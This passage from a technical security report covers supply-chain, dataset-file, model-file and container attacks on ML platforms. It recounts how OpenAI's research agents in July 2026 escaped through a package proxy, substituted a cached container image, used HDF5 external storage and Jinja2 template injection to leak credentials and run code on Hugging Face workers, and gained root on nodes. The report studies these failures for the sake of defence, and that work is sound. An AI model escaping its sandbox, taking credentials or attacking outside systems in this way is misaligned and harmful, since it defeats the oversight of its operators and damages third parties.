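If nine out of ten bad releases disappear after three hours and the tenth lasts ten days, the average is 5,340 bad installs per release without a wait and 3,360 with one. The wait prevents 90% of the incidents but only 37% of the bad installs, because most of the installs come from the release that went unnoticed for ten days. The 90% figure probably matters more to an organisation, since a single bad install can expose its credentials.

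*T* should be the time until the organisation's own proxy stops supplying the file. If PyPI removes a release after three hours but the operator clears the package cache only after 24 hours, the total without a wait could reach 200 × 24 = 4,800.

Recent attacks on popular packages have mostly been short. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases in under three hours and the telnyx releases, part of the same campaign, in under four. Waiting three days before installing new releases would have avoided both, as well as the Ultralytics releases that Snyk timed. It would not have stopped anyone from installing the fake BoltDB module once that module was more than three days old.

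Willison (2026) suggests that waiting before installing new releases may be the best current defence, in the hope that somebody else will spot an attack first. If everyone waited, fewer people would be able to spot attacks. Some of the users who sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, for example, may have found the malware by installing it. Security researchers limit this problem because they scan new releases for PyPI and do not need to run them on important machines.

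Waiting also delays security fixes, which is a more serious drawback. An organisation that waits three days before installing each release leaves known flaws unpatched for those three days, even if attackers are already exploiting them. PyPI therefore recommends using a vulnerability scanner alongside the wait, and notes that two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default.

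An attacker might also try to avoid the wait by adding a malicious file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, as Willison reports.

### Digests and lock files

A cryptographic digest is a short string calculated from a file's bytes. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest. A client that has the right digest can therefore check the file it receives, whatever name the proxy stored it under. If OpenAI's system had requested the CyberGym image by digest, the software starting the container would have rejected the agents' substitute.

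The client has to get the checksum from somewhere other than the proxy. GitHub's researchers warn that an attacker who poisons a proxy may also be able to change the checksums it serves, so that the malicious file passes the check. Go reduces this risk with a separate public database of checksums.

Developers use a lock file to record the exact version and digest of every package a program needs, including packages that other packages require. PyPI warns that a list of names and versions alone is not a lock file. The digest matters when a cache is poisoned, because the name and version look right and only the bytes are wrong.

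Pinning, or fixing the version of a package to install, protected many users from the LiteLLM attack. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs during the attack took the latest version, and most of the rest used a pinned older version. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies and was also unaffected. Some users who had not chosen LiteLLM were exposed because another package they used depended on it without pinning a version.

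A digest stops substitution but not a release that was already malicious when the developer pinned it. Anyone who pinned the false BoltDB module received the same backdoor each time, with a matching digest. Developers also have to update lock files eventually, and an update made during the hours when a bad release is available pins the malware. It therefore makes sense to apply a waiting period when updating a lock file and to rely on the digests for installs between updates.

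### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file. A provenance record is more detailed. It typically names the source repository and the automated process that built the file, and is signed to prevent changes. Both can help a client judge a new release, for which it has no earlier digest.

The first two malicious versions in the Ultralytics attack came through the project's usual publishing process, so they had valid provenance records. The records were accurate, but the process had used a poisoned cache. They still helped investigators see that the fault lay in the source code or the build, not in a stolen token. The attacker uploaded the later two versions directly, without provenance records, so an installer set to require them could have refused those versions.

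That check works only if the project already publishes records and the installer enforces them. LiteLLM's attackers also bypassed the official publishing process, but LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system only after the attack. The system replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones, and PyPI can attach provenance to releases published through it. It removes the kind of token LiteLLM's attackers used, but only if the project also cancels its old tokens, which Ultralytics had not done.

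### Separate caches for different levels of trust

Operators can limit the spread of a poisoned file by giving untrusted jobs their own cache. Trusted jobs should never read from a cache that untrusted jobs can write to. In a package proxy, both uploads and downloads count as writes, because downloading a new package adds a file to the cache.

OpenAI's agents could attack the CyberGym image because the system that started target containers could pull images from an Artifactory cache that the agents could also reach. Keeping those images in a separate cache that the agents could not reach would have blocked that route even with the flaw unpatched. After the July intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers.

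Separate caches use more storage and repeat some downloads. They also don't protect against a malicious upstream release, which each cache will fetch for itself. A trusted job can also be compromised while it runs. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* warns that a compromised dependency in a well-protected build can steal the cache's credentials and use them to attack the project's other builds. The packages that a trusted job installs therefore need pinned digests too.

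## How a dataset file makes a worker leak secrets or run code

A worker that opens a stranger's dataset file may follow a pointer in it or expand a template, using permissions that the stranger never had. Most operators know that installing a package can run its author's code, but datasets seem safer because people think of them as rows of numbers, text or images.

### What a file can make its reader do

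A data format determines what a file can make a program do when the program reads it. With a CSV file, which is a table in plain text, the program does little more than split the text at the commas. HDF5, a format that scientists use for very large arrays, allows much more. The values of an HDF5 array may be in a separate file. A link can point to an object in another HDF5 file, and a "virtual dataset" can combine pieces of several HDF5 files. If the values are compressed in an unusual way, the HDF5 library may load a plugin, which is extra code, to decompress them.

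Some files in other formats list web addresses for the program reading them to fetch. Others contain templates, which are text with placeholders for a program to fill in, or name the code that should rebuild their contents.

These features are useful when colleagues share files on their own machines. But an HDF5 file can affect how much memory a program allocates, which other files it reads and which plugins it loads. In *HDF5 Audit Report*, Heber and Pourmal (2026) trace a series of security failures to programs that treated HDF5 as inert data.

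### One upload, step by step

Suppose someone uploads a folder containing an HDF5 file and a short configuration. The preview service handles it in four steps.

| Step | What the worker does | What the uploader controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the configuration | Looks up the dataset's subsets, splits and loading options | All of the text |
| Choosing a loader | Picks the platform's own code for that type of file | The type of file, and some of the loader's options |
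| Opening the files | Passes each file to a format library, which interprets it | The contents, including any pointers to other files |
| Returning the first rows | Stores up to 100 rows for the preview | What the rows contain, and so what visitors see |

On Hugging Face, the configuration is usually a block of settings at the top of the dataset's README file. The uploader can influence which loader runs and how, but cannot supply the loader. The loader relies on third-party format libraries. When it requests an array from the HDF5 library, the values may come from a different file, and nothing in the returned array shows this.

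The final step lets an attacker collect the results through the public preview. According to Hugging Face's summary of the July attack, which Schneier quotes, both flaws the agents used were in the same configuration-driven loader.

### How an HDF5 file exposed the worker's secrets

Every array in an HDF5 file has a header that gives its type and shape. The values are normally in the same file, but with a feature called external raw storage, the header lists one or more outside files and the position in each where the values start. A laboratory can use this to describe data that an instrument has already written, without copying it. The HDF5 library does not check that an outside file holds scientific data, and a program can read any file as a series of bytes.

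On 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents published a dataset whose HDF5 file listed local file paths as its storage. The worker that opened the dataset read the files at those paths on its own system, with its own permissions, and returned their contents as rows in the preview. One of the files was a special Linux file that exposed the production credentials in the worker's environment. The agent also obtained the worker's source code.

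The worker should have checked whether the storage path led outside the uploaded dataset. The attack ran no commands, so a security tool that looked only for unexpected programs would have missed it. The source code was probably also valuable, because it would have shown the agents how the loader processed a configuration. They ran their first command through that loader later the same day.

Before they did, an agent found another way to extract data with HDF5. OpenAI describes it as a heap over-read, an error in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory into whatever is next to it. The worker returned a small piece of that adjacent memory. An attacker has less control over an over-read than over a file path, but banning external files would not prevent over-reads.

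Hugging Face stopped the file disclosure by changing how its own software handles external references, according to Heber (2026). It did not need a new version of the HDF5 library.

### How a template ran commands

The agents ran commands using a feature of fsspec, a Python library that lets programs open files in many kinds of storage in the same way. Its ReferenceFileSystem component reads a description that lists virtual files and the real files and byte ranges that supply their contents. Researchers use it to read parts of huge archives without copying or converting them.

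Such a description may repeat the same long address thousands of times, so the format allows templates to shorten it. Jinja2, an engine that many websites use to fill in their pages, expands these templates. A Jinja2 template can contain expressions as well as placeholders. The expressions run inside Python and, unless the engine restricts them, can call functions that run commands on the machine.

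Normally a developer writes the template and outsiders supply only values, which Jinja2 inserts as text. At Hugging Face, the uploader could supply the template itself, a flaw known as template injection. The worker expanded the uploader's template without using Jinja2's sandboxed mode, which is designed for untrusted templates and blocks access to dangerous functions.

An agent first confirmed that the method could work, without running a command. Soon afterwards, an agent used it on a production worker. This was the first known time that OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol later repeated the attack on a different worker. In all, agents ran code on 41 workers. The shared pool probably made this easier, because repeated jobs are likely to land on different machines.

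### Why the address allowlist did not help

Hugging Face let the loader fetch data only from an allowlist of web addresses, to stop datasets from sending workers to arbitrary sites. This is a sensible defence against SSRF, the kind of flaw that first let agents out through OpenAI's package proxy.

The allowlist covered neither July flaw because, as Callahan explains, neither involved fetching a web address. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the list applied to remote destinations, not local paths. The HDF5 library opened local files directly through the operating system, so there was no web request to check. In the template attack, the harmful code ran while the worker was still expanding the description to work out its addresses, before the allowlist could check them.

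### The "remote-code dataset loader" in the first disclosure

Hugging Face described the attack differently in its disclosure of 16 July. It said the malicious dataset had run code in two ways, through a "remote-code dataset loader" and through a template injection in a dataset configuration. The template injection is clearly the Jinja2 flaw. The "remote-code dataset loader" does not fit the HDF5 flaw well, because that flaw ran no code.

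The phrase resembles `trust_remote_code`, an old setting that let datasets run their own Python programs, called loading scripts. *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach*, by techscoop, discussed these scripts when explaining the disclosure. However, Hugging Face had removed them from its datasets library a year before the attack, and its technical timeline of 27 July names only HDF5 external storage and Jinja2. The security company Elastic reads the timeline as a clarification of the two routes in the first disclosure. OpenAI's report, which reconstructs the attack from the agents' side, also places the HDF5 leak first and identifies the template flaw as the one that ran commands.

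"Remote-code dataset loader" was most likely an early, inaccurate label for the HDF5 route or for the loader that both attacks used. Hugging Face published the first disclosure only three days after the intrusion ended. The later account is a safer guide for defenders, because an operator who relied on the first might disable code in datasets but leave external storage enabled.

### Who should stop a file from reaching outside itself

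The HDF Group, which maintains the HDF5 format and library, objected when a presentation at the Black Hat security conference referred to "the HDF5 vulnerability". Its response, *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*, points out that external raw storage has been a documented feature since HDF5 1.0.0 in November 1998, and that the library behaved as intended. The group calls the attack a confused deputy problem, in which someone without access to a resource tricks a program that has access into using it for them. The library has no permissions of its own and could read the worker's secrets only because the worker had access to them.

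This is a fair account of the file disclosure, and it means that updating the library would not have stopped the attack. But the group also says there was no HDF5 memory-safety error, which is hard to reconcile with the heap over-read in OpenAI's report. OpenAI does not identify the faulty code, so the error could have been in the HDF5 library or in software around it.

Heber and Pourmal's audit found that older releases of the library repeatedly used sizes, counts and offsets from a file without checking them first. They provisionally rate the resulting memory errors as a high risk. They also found that some checks on file contents exist only as assertions, which released versions may leave out. These findings give some reason to suspect the library, so services should keep it up to date as well as restrict what it can do.

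Hugging Face bears the main responsibility for the file disclosure because it knew that its files came from strangers and decided what its workers could access. The HDF5 library cannot distinguish a colleague's file from an attacker's. The HDF Group's *Released*, which announced the audit, states the general rule that the component supplying the access should also set the policy for using it. The rule is convenient for the HDF Group, whose executive director is one of the audit's two authors, but it gives the decision to the party that knows where the files come from.

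h5py, the usual Python interface to HDF5, gave services no direct way to forbid external storage. Its maintainers said an application could check every dataset itself, but that this was laborious. They recommended sandboxing untrusted files and asked the HDF5 developers for controls that would cover all references to outside files.

Another team had made this mistake before Hugging Face. Vulners' *Keras has a Local File Disclosure via HDF5 External Storage* reproduces an earlier advisory for Keras, a machine-learning library. A malicious file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, could use external storage to make Keras read local files. The flaw in Hugging Face's service was a zero-day, but the technique was already public. When separate teams make the same mistake with the same feature, HDF5's defaults are part of the problem. Heber acknowledges that "working as designed"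 does not settle the matter.

Removing the feature from the format would be a poor solution, because scientific archives may contain files that have relied on it for decades. The HDF Group instead proposes an untrusted-file profile, a set of restrictions for opening files from strangers. In Heber and Pourmal's version, the library would refuse outside files and plugins by default and limit the number of objects, the amount of data and the memory that a file could require. The HDF Group asked developers in *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* which features their work needs and which the profile should reject. The answers matter because people will switch off a profile that blocks too many ordinary files. The profile was still a proposal when the audit came out on 31 August.

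The library probably bears more of the responsibility for the template flaw. Most descriptions use templates only to insert addresses, so a library could expand them in Jinja2's sandbox without breaking much. HDF5 has no equally easy fix, because external storage exists to read outside files. Even so, Hugging Face did not have to accept such descriptions from uploaders.

### Earlier flaws in dataset tools

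Loading a dataset once normally involved running code from it, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. A loading script could download files from several places and arrange them into rows, but it could also do anything else the user's account allowed.

From June 2024, users had to opt in before the library would run a script. This was a weak safeguard, because anyone who needed the data had to allow the script, and few people were likely to read it first. Version 4.0 stopped supporting scripts in July 2025, which removed the most obvious way for a dataset to run code. But two months later, version 4.1 added support for HDF5, a format whose files can point to other files.

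Simpler formats have had problems too. Parquet, the format Hugging Face converts datasets to, mostly holds plain values. But each file also includes a schema describing its columns, and two serious flaws came from programs that trusted the schema too much.

CVE-2023-47248 was a flaw in PyArrow, the library that Hugging Face's datasets library uses to read Parquet files. PyArrow lets programmers define their own column types, and one way of defining them saved the definition as a pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. PyArrow loaded these definitions automatically when it read a file's schema, so an attacker could run code on any machine that used it to open a malicious file. The flaw affected versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0, which were released over more than four years. Version 14.0.1, released in November 2023, no longer loads such types automatically.

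CVE-2025-30065, published in April 2025, affected parquet-avro, a Java module that turns Parquet records into program objects. A file's schema could name a Java class, and the module created an object of that class without checking whether the class was safe. Creating an object can have side effects, such as contacting another machine, so an attacker could look for an installed class with harmful ones.

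The parquet-avro flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, which overstates the danger for many users. It affects only programs that map records to Java classes in particular ways, and the attacker also needs a suitable class. The first fix, in version 1.15.1, restricted which classes a schema could name, but the default list still allowed some harmful ones, so the maintainers tightened the list in version 1.15.2.

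### Defences at the parser

A preview service can reject any uploaded HDF5 file that stores its data outside the file. This causes little inconvenience, since the uploader can usually put the data inside the file. The HDF Group recommends applying the same rule to external links, virtual datasets and plugins, because an attacker who finds one of these blocked will try another. If a service must support references between files, Heber and Pourmal suggest confining them to an approved folder, refusing absolute paths and paths that go up the directory tree, and logging each reference that the reader follows.

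Scanning a file before opening it does not fully protect against attack, because the file or the target of a reference may change between the scan and the read. Heber and Pourmal therefore want the reader to use the same open file that it scanned, or confirm that the file is identical, and to recheck each target when following a reference.

Even before the HDF Group's profile is available, operators can switch off plugin loading in HDF5 and use operating-system controls to block the reader's access to other files. If a service still follows file-supplied references while it has access to sensitive files, Heber and Pourmal say operators should contain the problem within 24 hours of discovering it, or before the next job runs if that is sooner.

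Removing templates is safer than sandboxing them. A preview service can require descriptions to give every address in full, which only makes them somewhat longer. Where templates are necessary, Jinja2's sandbox is much better than no restriction, but researchers have found ways to escape it, including CVE-2025-27516, which its maintainers fixed in March 2025.

cloudmagazin (2026) recommends letting only vetted loaders and templates run in a data pipeline. That could have stopped the template attack, but probably not the HDF5 disclosure, because the platform's own loader opened the file. A review of a loader has to cover what its format libraries can do as well as the loader's own code.

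These measures deal with capabilities the operator knows about. To limit the damage from an unknown one, a service can convert each dataset to a plain format in a worker that holds no secrets. A trusted process first downloads the dataset's files and copies them into a new sandbox with no credentials and no network access. A converter in the sandbox then reads the files and writes out simple columns. It needs no token, even for a private dataset, because the trusted process has already downloaded the files. Another process checks and publishes the result.

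If a malicious file then makes the converter return its environment, the preview shows nothing of value. If the file runs code, it can corrupt its dataset's preview, but it has no credentials to steal and must escape the sandbox to do more. Hugging Face's pipeline already converted datasets to Parquet, but its workers held credentials while handling the original files, so the conversion offered little protection.

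The publishing process should treat the converter's output as untrusted, because an attacker who controls the converter can write a malicious Parquet file. It should accept only standard column types and ignore any instructions in the schema for rebuilding objects. Files uploaded as Parquet need the same conversion as any others, since the PyArrow and parquet-avro flaws both involved Parquet files.

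Starting a new sandbox for every dataset takes time and computing power. A service can save some of both by processing CSV and plain text in longer-lived workers, provided these hold no secrets either. Every worker also needs limits on memory and running time. Heber and Pourmal describe a flaw in Keras in which an HDF5 file declared an enormous array and the program tried to reserve memory for all of it. Without a limit, one such small upload could crash a worker and delay everyone else's previews.

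## How a model file runs code when it is loaded

The intruders of July 2026 got into Hugging Face through dataset files, but a model file can give an attacker the same foothold. A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers and cannot run code. But people may also store instructions for rebuilding the model, Python code that defines how it works, and a configuration file that a library uses to assemble it with the weights. An attacker can use any of these to run code on the machine that loads the model, and a defence against one often does not protect against the others.

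### Pickled weights

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A model is harder to save than plain numbers or text because a library defines its type and it contains objects of other types. Pickle handles this by writing a short program into the file. When someone loads the file, Python runs the program's instructions one at a time to rebuild the object.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. When a user saves the model, the library supplies the names of the weights file and a function that can read it, and pickle writes both names into the saved model. When the model is loaded, Python imports the function, calls it with the file name and puts the result into the model.

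When Python loads a pickle file, it calls the functions named in the file without checking that they have anything to do with models. If an attacker writes a file that names a function for running system commands, Python will call it. Pickle is designed to work this way, so a patch cannot remove the danger without also removing the feature.

People have warned since at least 2011 that loading a pickle file can run code. PyTorch still chose pickle as its official format for saving models in 2018. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) says this choice effectively made pickle the industry standard.

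Pickled models remain common. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. At the last point, in March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickled model. These repositories received over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but most of those downloads came from repositories that also offered the model in a safer format. Repositories with only pickled models received more than 400 million downloads a month, which better indicates how often users had no safer format to choose.

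### Custom code that a repository asks the user to trust

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, contains code for many established model designs. A publisher with a newer design can put Python files in the model's repository. The library runs these files during loading only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then has all of that user's permissions.

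Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted the repositories that rely on custom code on five hubs. They found 36,697 on Hugging Face, or 1.74% of its 2.1 million. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. On two much smaller hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, all 42 repositories relied on it.

These counts may be somewhat high, because the researchers included any repository that contained certain file names, whether or not the model needed those files. But the low percentage for Hugging Face understates the practical importance of custom code. The repository of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, included custom code. The number of new repositories with custom code also jumped in months when companies released major models, reaching 4,898 in April 2025.

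The researchers then identified the Python files that could run during loading, about half of the 128,487 they had collected, and checked them with four analysis tools. The results give little evidence of malware. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there were for a kind of programmer's check that carries little risk. YARA, which searches for known malicious patterns, flagged 7.0%, but most of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format.

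More worryingly, their review of about 600 developer discussions found that some developers thought `trust_remote_code` only let the library read a model's metadata, while others confused it with pinning the repository to one revision. Anyone who turns on `trust_remote_code` should also pin the revision. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account and changes the code, a user who reviewed and pinned an earlier revision will keep running the code they reviewed.

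### Configuration that loads code without asking

For about six months, a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, let a model's configuration file make the library download and run code from any repository on the hub, even if the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. Users had good reason to think that this setting, combined with a safe model format, would prevent strangers' code from running.

Pluto Security, which found the flaw, explains it in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Transformers copied every field of the downloaded configuration into its own settings, including private fields that only the library should have set. One private field selected the code for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates different parts of its input. The library could fetch faster versions of that code, called kernels, from the hub.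 If the private field named a repository, Transformers downloaded the Python package there and imported it, which ran the code inside.

The developers had seen that attention settings needed protection. Transformers removed the private field when it saved a configuration and overrode the equivalent public field when it read one. But it did not check the private field when reading, which left the vulnerability.

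The flaw entered Transformers with version 4.56.0 on 29 August 2025. Pluto Security reported it on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. The library now ignores the private field, and a similar one, in downloaded configurations. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for kernels outside an official collection. This requirement is probably the more valuable change because it would still apply if an attacker found another way to name a kernel. Pluto Security points out that a list of forbidden fields works only if developers foresee every dangerous one, and would prefer a list of permitted fields.

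INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every Transformers version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security's narrower range, which starts at 4.56.0, is more convincing because the company identified the change that introduced the flaw. The attack also required an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions during those six months, but only 1.7 million downloads of kernels. The smaller figure is closer to the real exposure, although it leaves out machines that received kernels inside a ready-made container image.

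An attack that needs no decision from the victim is especially dangerous on a hub where malicious uploads can spread quickly. Pluto Security describes a repository, exposed by the security company HiddenLayer in 2026, that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and drew about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, but victims had to run a script themselves, whereas an attack using CVE-2026-4372 would only have required them to load the model.

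### Services that load models for other people

Hubs and companies also load models automatically. A hub may load a model to convert it to another format, or to run it and return its answers, which is called inference. Companies often load new models in automated test systems. Malicious code in the model gets the permissions of the service that loads it, which can be much broader than those of one user.

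Hugging Face had a service that made models safer by converting them to Safetensors, a format that holds only data. In 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the service by submitting a malicious model for conversion. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could then pose as Hugging Face's conversion bot and propose changes to any repository on the hub, or take over other models that users submitted for conversion. Many maintainers would probably have accepted the bot's changes because its purpose was to improve security.

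A conversion service can avoid this by opening the original file in a separate process that holds no credentials, an arrangement that also suits dataset previews.

Inference is harder to protect because the service has to keep the model running. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers complained about managed hosting platforms restricting custom code. The restriction inconveniences people with unusual models but is sensible wherever different customers' models share machines or credentials.

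### How well scanners and restricted loaders work

Anyone who has to open a pickle file can check it with a scanner first. Most scanners search the file for functions known to be dangerous. A restricted loader instead opens the file but refuses to call any function that is not on an approved list.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a restricted loader that makes a separate list of allowed types and functions for each machine-learning library. It starts from the type of model the user expects and analyzes the library's source code to find which other types and functions such a model could need. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall inserts a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it.

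The test used 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. The table shows how many benign models the restricted loaders loaded and how many the scanners passed without a warning.

| Tool | Type | Benign models accepted | Malicious models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 201 (79.8%) | 84 (100%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Restricted loader | 157 (62.3%) | 84 (100%) |
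| ModelScan | Scanner | 236 (93.7%) | 75 (89.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 252 (100%) | 44 (52.4%) |

The 95 benign models that PyTorch's loader refused came from four of the 16 libraries, which save objects of their own types along with the weights. PyTorch's loader accepted every model from the other 12. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 but failed on two models that PyTorch's loader could load. The researchers favored libraries that define their own model types, so the test probably understates how practical restricted loading is. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickled models, 15.4% contained a file that PyTorch's loader would refuse.

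The perfect scores against malicious models also call for some caution, because the malicious files called functions that no ordinary model needs, and a restricted loader blocks those easily. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do harm by combining functions that the list permits. The figures may also overstate how well the scanners work, because scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious samples on Hugging Face, and samples collected this way exclude malware that no scanner has noticed.

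Other researchers have tried to evade scanners. Liu and colleagues identified 22 ways in which five common frameworks load pickled data, and all the scanners they tested missed 19 of them. They also collected 133 risky functions that a malicious file could call, and the best scanner missed 89% of these. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested ten scanners and four hubs, and one class of its attacks evaded the scanners 63% of the time. One example attack also got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

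These percentages do not measure how much malware on hubs goes unnoticed, because the researchers designed their files to avoid detection. But a capable attacker would do the same, so a clean scan is only weak evidence that a file is safe.

Warnings from scanners can be hard to interpret too. Hugging Face's scanner flagged a language model from the flair library that had more than a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations and the library's source code, which few users would do.

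Scanners offer even less protection against custom code. Siddiq and colleagues ran four widely used scanners on their collection, and none reported anything in the code that could run during loading. This is little evidence that the code is safe, because these tools mainly inspect model files, not the Python code beside them. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs to document automated scanning, and none provided a full sandbox for custom code.

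### What each defence covers

| Defence | Pickled weights | Custom code | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting only Safetensors weights | Closed | Open | Open |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Closed, apart from flaws in the loader | Open | Open |
| PickleBall | Closed, unless permitted functions can do harm | Open | Open |
| Scanning model files | Partly closed | Mostly open | Open |
| Leaving `trust_remote_code` off | Open | Closed | Known flaw closed from Transformers 5.3.0 |
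| Loading in a sandbox without credentials | Code can run, but with little to steal | Same | Same |

None of these measures detects weights that someone has altered to make the model itself misbehave. That is a separate problem, because the altered model doesn't need to run any extra code.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch introduced its restricted loader in version 1.13 as an option called `weights_only`. According to PyTorch, the loader accepts plain arrays of weights and some basic data types, and it cannot import anything new while reading a file. The option became the default in version 2.6.

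The change broke some existing programs. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki told developers that plain weights should load as before, but files containing whole model objects would now fail. To load such a file, a developer would have to set `weights_only` to false, which removes the protection. For some other kinds of object, the developer could approve individual types and functions.

Careful users had turned on `weights_only` before it became the default, but it did not fully protect them. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the OSV vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let a malicious file run commands even with the option on. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and all earlier versions, and was fixed in 2.6.0, the same release that made the option the default.

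Another flaw followed in January 2026. The restricted loader did not properly check some of a file's instructions and storage details, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and perhaps run code. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates it 8.8 (high), and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two Debian releases as vulnerable. One of them supplies PyTorch 2.6.0, so its users have the safer default and the fix for the 2025 flaw, but not the fix for this one.

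PyTorch can also load TorchScript, a format that stores a model as a program. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of a talk at the 2025 Black Hat conference, reports that PyTorch loaded TorchScript files with separate code that `weights_only` did not restrict. Researchers from Alibaba Cloud used this to run code through Transformers and vLLM, a popular program for inference. Both projects have since issued patches, but some other software stayed exposed because its developers had pinned an old version of PyTorch.

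The restricted loader is still far safer than ordinary pickle. It stopped every malicious model in the PickleBall test, and an attacker now needs a flaw in the loader, whereas before any malicious pickle file would work. PyTorch does not treat it as a complete defence, though, and the current *torch.load* documentation still includes the warning "Never load data from an untrusted source."

### Formats that hold only data

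Safetensors avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions to run. A file begins with a header of at most 100 MB that gives the name, type and shape of each array of weights, and the raw numbers follow. Hugging Face developed the format and released it in 2022. It is now the default for distributing models on the Hugging Face hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), and the format's developers are working with the PyTorch team to build it into PyTorch's core.

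A simple format still needs careful checks. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of Safetensors, found that the library did not properly compare the header with the size of the data. An attacker could append data to a valid file to make it valid in another format as well. Two programs could then read the same file as two different models, so a company might test one model and deploy the other. This flaw was much less serious than letting every file name a function for Python to call.

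Using Safetensors for the weights does not make the rest of a repository safe. The configuration attack on Transformers worked regardless of how the publisher had stored the weights. Many repositories also keep an old pickled copy of the model after converting it to Safetensors. An operator should configure its software to reject pickle files, so that a program cannot fall back on one when the Safetensors file is missing or damaged.

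### Why people still use pickle

The main argument for pickle is compatibility. It can save almost any Python object, so a researcher can store a model together with its optimiser, the component that adjusts the weights during training, and later resume training from the same point. Safetensors stores only arrays. Converting a model to another format can also cause errors, and an older model that still works may have no maintainer to convert it.

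PyTorch's restricted loader rejects models from the flair library, so flair turns the restriction off when it loads them. Flair's users may never learn that they have lost a safeguard PyTorch provides by default.

Kellas and colleagues expect pickle and the safer formats to coexist. Even when a company releases a model as Safetensors, other people sometimes add pickle files to modified versions. The researchers found a pickled file of training settings in modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-R1, all originally available as Safetensors.

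The compatibility argument is strong for a researcher's own unfinished work, where the same person saves and loads the file, but much weaker for a model that strangers will download. In the broader sample, almost 85% of repositories held only files that PyTorch's restricted loader would accept. Those files contain little beyond weights and basic data, so most should be easy to convert.

Even the awkward cases often contain information that users do not need. For 12 of the flair models, PickleBall's list left out some types in the file. The models still loaded and gave the same answers, because the missing parts were leftover information about training. Publishers could usually omit such information or put it in a separate file that users don't have to open to use the model.

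### Loading models in a sandbox

The two best-known safety options, `weights_only` and `trust_remote_code`, have each failed at least once, so Pluto Security recommends treating every model load as if it could run code. It advises platforms to load models in isolated containers with no access to the host's credentials, no outbound network access and very limited file access. As with datasets, a separate process can download the files beforehand.

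For a model with a standard design, the operator can load the pickled file just once, in a sandbox, save its weights as Safetensors, and then discard both the sandbox and the original file. The operator should also write a new configuration that contains only approved fields. Malicious code in the original could still tamper with the converted weights, but the conversion would not copy that code to the machines that run the model.

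Conversion does not help with custom code, which has to run whenever the model does, so the sandbox must also cover inference. Even without escaping the sandbox, malicious code could read users' questions or change the model's answers. Operators should review such code before using it, pin the revision they reviewed, and avoid sending confidential material to the model. If several customers use the service, each needs a separate sandbox so that code from one customer's model cannot read another's data.

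## From a container to the machine beneath it

Dataset workers and model loaders usually run in containers. If an attacker takes over a container, the natural next target is the node it runs on. An attacker with root access (full administrator rights) to the node can read the files and memory of every pod on it and take the credentials they hold. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained root on nodes at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. At Hugging Face they mostly used permissions that the cluster granted, and at OpenAI they exploited a kernel flaw.

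### What a container separates and what it shares

A container's programs are ordinary processes on the node, and the node's kernel isolates them from other processes, as Kubewarden's *Kubernetes security, from admission to runtime* explains. Linux does this mainly with namespaces, control groups and system call filters.

Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the machine, with its own list of processes, network connections and disks. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time the group can use, which stops one job from starving the others but doesn't hide anything from that job. A program makes a system call whenever it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file or send data, and a filter can refuse the calls that a container has no reason to make. In Kubernetes, an administrator generally has to turn this filter on.

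Every call that passes the filter goes to the kernel that serves the other containers and the node itself. The kernel contains millions of lines of code. It enforces the namespaces, limits and filters, so an attacker who takes control of it through one faulty function can ignore all of these restrictions.

### Pods that may touch the node

Some pods have to work on the node itself, such as storage drivers, which attach disks for other pods. Kubernetes therefore has settings that remove parts of a pod's isolation.

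| Setting | What the pod gains |
|---|---|
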